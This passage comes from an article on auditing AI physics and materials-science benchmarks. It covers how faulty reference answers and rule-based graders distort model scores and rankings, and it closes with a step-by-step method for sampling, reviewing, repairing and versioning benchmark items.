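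Dropping questions explains only about 4 of the 64 points gained on PHYBench and 5 of the 82 gained on PRISM-Physics. Most of the rest must come from the change in grading. Both benchmarks originally used rule-based graders, which the researchers replaced with a language model that compares each answer with the reference. The old graders had rejected not only the rope-tension formula but also a set of answers about an Olympic diver that the reviewer called identical to the reference. PRISM-Physics's designers had reported close agreement between their formula matching and experts, but that result did not guarantee that the grader was reliable. The audit used only the benchmark's final-answer grading, not its scores for individual steps.

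UGPhysics also checks formulas by rule, but it sends answers to a language model too. Only three of 22 rejections were grader errors. This supports hybrid grading, although the researchers had replaced the benchmark's original judge with a newer model.

The PHYBench grader distorted the ranking too. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 points under the original rules, and the two were within half a point of each other after correction.

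The researchers used the same grader on CMT-Benchmark before and after repairing 29 questions, and they excluded only one question. Excluding it could raise the score from 61.0% to 62.2% at most. The remaining 25 points of the increase come almost entirely from the repaired questions.

CritPt is the hardest case to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score of 32.3% on 70 challenges equals 22.6 solved challenges. Even if all of those were among the 56 that the team audited, its score on that subset would have been 40%. The team measured 82.6% on the same 56 before changing any questions. At least 42 points of the rise must come from differences in how the two groups ran and graded the test, including their reference answers.

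The researchers reasonably attribute the gap mostly to evaluation, but they could not compare their answers with the official ones. They also let reviewers use AI tools, and if a reviewer's solution and the model's contained the same mistake, the model's answer would count as correct. An independent correction of CritPt makes this less worrying. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

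### What an audit of failures misses

As with TheoPhysEval, reviewing only rejected answers misses any wrong reference answer that the model matched. A model can match one by memorising the published answer, making the same mistake as the question's author, or guessing. The HLE-Physics audit made such misses more likely because it excluded any question on which at least one of five attempts was accepted. Random guessing among five options has a 67% chance of matching the reference answer at least once in five attempts.

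CMT-Benchmark shows how many defects such an audit can miss. The reviewers found only 20 of its 50 questions free of defects, but GPT-5.6 Sol's original score was 61%, equivalent to 30.5 questions. At least 10.5 of those marks must therefore have come from the 30 defective questions, so the grader accepted at least 35% of the model's answers to them. Some of these answers may have been right, because a question can lack an assumption and still lead most solvers to the intended result.

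Hidden defects can also lower a score. After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 19 of the 116 remaining HLE questions. The reviewers had examined only 12 of the 116, so they had not checked at least seven of those 19. Some may have faulty reference answers that the model matched once by luck.

Auditing only the questions one model failed also favours that model over others. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 points before the audit to 3.0 points after it. The audit removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, including some on which Fable may have received credit, but kept any faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed and Fable had failed. That could account for most of the new gap.

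Across all six benchmarks, 45 questions remained that GPT-5.6 Sol got right at most once in four attempts. Some of the failures are useful to designers because the model got most of the physics right. In one problem about particle diagrams, it found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) in every attempt but added their reciprocals instead of the factors. In another, it applied an argument about the centre of mass to the places where a projectile's fragments land, although the fragments can land at different times. Even a question with a short derivation can therefore be hard for a strong model if it has a condition that is easy to overlook.

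### Other audits of science benchmarks

The research organisation FutureHouse had already audited Humanity's Last Exam and concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The 86 faulty physics questions make up 43% of the text-only set, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the questions GPT-5.6 Sol passed. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the physics count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers.

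Two projects from 2026, HLE-Verified and SciCode-Verified, also found that scores rose substantially after experts corrected the items. SciCode tests scientific programming, so the problem extends beyond questions whose answer is a number or formula.

The expert-written benchmarks in the physics audit had more defects than those drawn from courses and examinations. Reviewers found faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark's questions and 38% of the CritPt challenges they examined. The other three benchmarks had faults in at least 13% to 26% of the questions sampled. Part of the difference arose because reviewers checked the first two more thoroughly. But students and teachers have also used textbook problems for years and found mistakes in them, while only one person may have solved an original research-level question before its release.

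### MatSciBench's anomalous scores

When a newer and generally stronger model scores well below an older one, the cause may be the benchmark. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had an uncorrected score of 26.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 36.9% on the full set a year earlier. MatSciBench's results from October 2025 contain two similar cases. GPT-5 scored 64.9% on the text-only questions, almost 6 points below the older GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 77.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

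These gaps are too large to be chance. GPT-5 got 60 fewer questions right than GPT-4.1. The scores by difficulty tier help to narrow down the other possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence in the October 2025 scores | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Responses cut off at the length limit | Unlikely, because GPT-5 trailed GPT-4.1 by a similar margin on easy (5.9 points), medium (5.3) and hard (6.6) questions | Count the responses that reached the limit |
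| Answers that the program couldn't find or read | Plausible, because this could affect every tier | Regrade the full responses by answer matching |
| A wrong model version or reasoning setting | Plausible | Run 100 questions again with recorded settings |
| A mistake in the table | GPT-5's medium and hard scores are identical to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which may be a coincidence | Recalculate both from the stored verdicts |
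| Faulty references that older models happened to match | Possible, but it would take many such questions | Have specialists solve those that only GPT-4.1 got right |
| Weaker scientific reasoning | Unlikely for GPT-5, given its results elsewhere | Compare the models on several other benchmarks |

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on reasoning from a different science. On QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, GPT-5 scored 92.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 72.0%.

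The 2026 version of the MatSciBench paper has a new main table without the two anomalies. Its appendix still has the October 2025 scores, so Zhang and colleagues now give two different scores for the same model on the same 1,025 text-only questions.

| Model | October 2025 | 2026 main table | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | 68.5% | +14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.9% | 75.0% | +10.1 |
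| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 75.2% | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 73.4% | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.1% | 67.0% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.7% | 68.5% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.4% | 74.4% | −2.9 |
| o4-mini | 74.3% | 71.2% | −3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.6% | 67.4% | −4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 62.5% | −4.8 |

Small models' scores changed too, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 30.9% to 38.8% and Qwen2.5-32B from 33.3% to 44.9%. Random variation can't explain this, because when the researchers ran the small models three times, the reported spread in overall accuracy was never more than 0.7 points. Since so many unrelated models' scores changed, the most likely cause is a change to the prompts, the extraction of answers or the grading, though we can't tell which from the scores alone.

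Different units are a less likely explanation than they would seem from the grading rules alone. In the 2026 paper, the testers add the reference answer's unit to each question whose answer has one, so a model that gives the spring's strength in gigapascals has not followed the instructions.

The new scores change some earlier conclusions. In the new table, letting models write code lowers GPT-4.1's score by only 0.1 points instead of 9, and it raises the scores of the other four standard models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 99 questions about processes fell from 75.8% to 65.7%, a change of ten questions. Its deficit on questions about properties, which looked convincing in the old results, shrank from 9 points to about 6. The new table is better to cite because its order of models agrees more closely with other benchmarks, though this is only indirect evidence that the new grading is right.

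On the 315 questions with images, GPT-5 leads the 2026 table with 53.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 51.4%. The researchers attribute 69% of the substantive errors on these questions to misreading the image. Models correctly answered 27% of questions with mechanical plots, compared with 67% of those with data tables. An auditor should have two specialists read the required value from each plot. If their readings differ by more than the 5% tolerance, the reference answer is too precise for the figure, and some of the answers counted as misreadings may not be errors.

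The newest MatSciBench results raise the same kind of doubt as the old ones. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports "rule accuracy" scores of 74.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.6% for GPT-5.2. If these scores cover all 1,340 questions, as the description suggests, the older GPT-5 scored 69.9%, calculated from its text and image results in the 2026 table. Even if a rule-based grader rejected all 104 formula answers, a score would fall by at most 7.8 points, so formulas can't fully explain the 10.3-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also trailed GPT-5 on QFT-Bench, with 78.7% against 92.0%. A low reasoning setting might explain both results, which is why testers need to publish their settings.

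### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. Faulty items make saturation harder to recognise, because models lose marks when the reference answer is wrong, and readers may mistake those lost marks for room to improve.

Faulty grading can have the same effect. QFT-Bench first checks formulas with SymPy, then sends any that fail to a language model judge. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% with the judge, but would have scored 68% with the symbolic check alone. Twelve of the 39 models tested scored above 95%, which means each got at least 72 of the 75 questions right. The benchmark was saturated on release, but the symbolic scores would have made it look far from saturated. Some of the top scores may be slightly too high, because the judge was given the full reference solution, which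 made a grader accept more wrong answers in an earlier comparison.

In materials science, for example, two versions of a Qwen model scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, the set of Indian entrance examination questions, but were 18.7 points apart on a new benchmark, FrontierMat (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). FrontierMat contains 330 multiple-choice problems from current academic and industrial research, in which the model must identify what a real study found. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, and five general-purpose models all failed the same 129 problems.

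The researchers used two checks that any benchmark designer can copy. First, they redrew the set of problems at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and ranked the models each time. Astra came first in 97% of the draws, so its lead doesn't depend on a few problems that happened to suit it. Second, they measured each problem's *discrimination*, which is the correlation between models' scores on that problem and their scores on the rest. Of the 177 problems where scores varied, 73% had a positive correlation. A negative correlation can mean that strong models lose marks because the reference answer is wrong. With only six models, though, the correlation for a single problem is very noisy, so a negative value is a reason to read the problem rather than remove it.

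Neither check can distinguish a very hard problem from a faulty one that every model fails. If 5% of FrontierMat's answers were wrong, about 16 problems would be affected, most of them probably among the 129 unsolved ones. Experts reviewed every problem and the researchers fixed the answers before testing any model, which reduces this risk. To measure the remaining risk, a second specialist could attempt a sample of the unsolved problems without seeing the answers.

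High scores on closed questions also don't mean that a model can do research on its own. Ansari and colleagues used AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and couldn't fully solve any of them. A high score on TheoPhysEval wouldn't show that a model can do research either, because each of its problems came with a known solution. Designers who replace a saturated benchmark need to decide whether to write harder closed questions or test a different ability.

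### How to run an audit

A designer can start with quick automatic checks, using a program to recalculate numerical answers, test formulas with sample values, and flag impossible signs or units. The designer should then run at least four strong models from different developers, with several attempts each, and save every response in full. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the designer should check the reference early, although the models may share a mistake.

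These runs can also expose flawed questions before release. The QFT-Bench team read Claude Sonnet 5's responses to its draft questions to find undefined notation, missing assumptions and unclear targets, then rewrote the questions.

Reviewers should work or teach in the subfield they review and should not have written or selected the items. For MatSciBench, someone who teaches materials science would recognise a textbook convention such as the definition of a reaction rate, but questions on polymers and semiconductors need specialists in those areas. The Yale team let reviewers skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise, which is better than making them guess.

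Each item needs two specialists to review it separately. They should solve the problem before they see the reference answer, the model's answer or any AI-written review. A third specialist then settles disagreements. At half an hour per review, reviewing 400 items twice would take about 400 hours, plus the time needed to settle disagreements.

**What to sample.** The sample must include items that models got right, and reviewers shouldn't know which these are. Dividing the items into groups by the models' results lets the designer concentrate on the likeliest faults and still estimate the total. Here is an invented example for 1,025 items:

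| Group | Items | Reviewed | Faults found | Estimated faults in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model fails | 150 | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Some models fail | 250 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Every model passes | 625 | 150 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 1,025 | 400 | 116 | 165 |

The estimated defect rate is 16%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. An audit of only the items that every model fails would have found 90 faults and missed nearly half of the total. Reviewers can also mark the models' answers to the sampled items, so the same audit measures the grader's errors.

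Repairing a faulty item is better than dropping it if a specialist can add the missing assumption or correct the answer without making the problem easier. Dropping items can change the mix of topics and remove the hardest problems. A second specialist should solve each repaired item from the new text alone. If the only evidence for a new reference answer is that a model gave it, the item should stay out of the scored set until someone has derived the answer independently.

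The designer can then separate the effects of the two kinds of correction by publishing four scores for each model:

| | Original grader | Corrected grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | Published score | Effect of better grading |
| Corrected items | Effect of better items | Final score |

Testers can calculate the top row from stored responses. They can also reuse stored responses for items where only the reference answer changed, but they have to run the models again on items whose wording changed.

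**How to version corrections.** MatSciBench shows why this matters. Its 2026 paper assigns difficulty by a majority vote based on the response lengths of six models, where the earlier version used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The number of hard questions fell from about 270 to 209, so a score on "hard" questions is meaningless without the version. These rules prevent most of the confusion:

1. Give every release a version number and never change a released file. Print the version beside every score.
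2. Give each item a permanent identifier, and don't reuse the identifiers of withdrawn items.
3. Publish a log with the old and new text, the reason for each change, the evidence and the date.
4. Record changes to prompts, answer extraction, graders and difficulty labels in the same log, because they can change scores as much as corrections to the items.
5. Rescore older models on the new version, or mark their scores as not comparable.
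6. Give users a way to report errors, and set a date for the next review.

The last rule is necessary because one audit rarely finds every defect. Experts checked the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark was created, but later audits still found defects in it.
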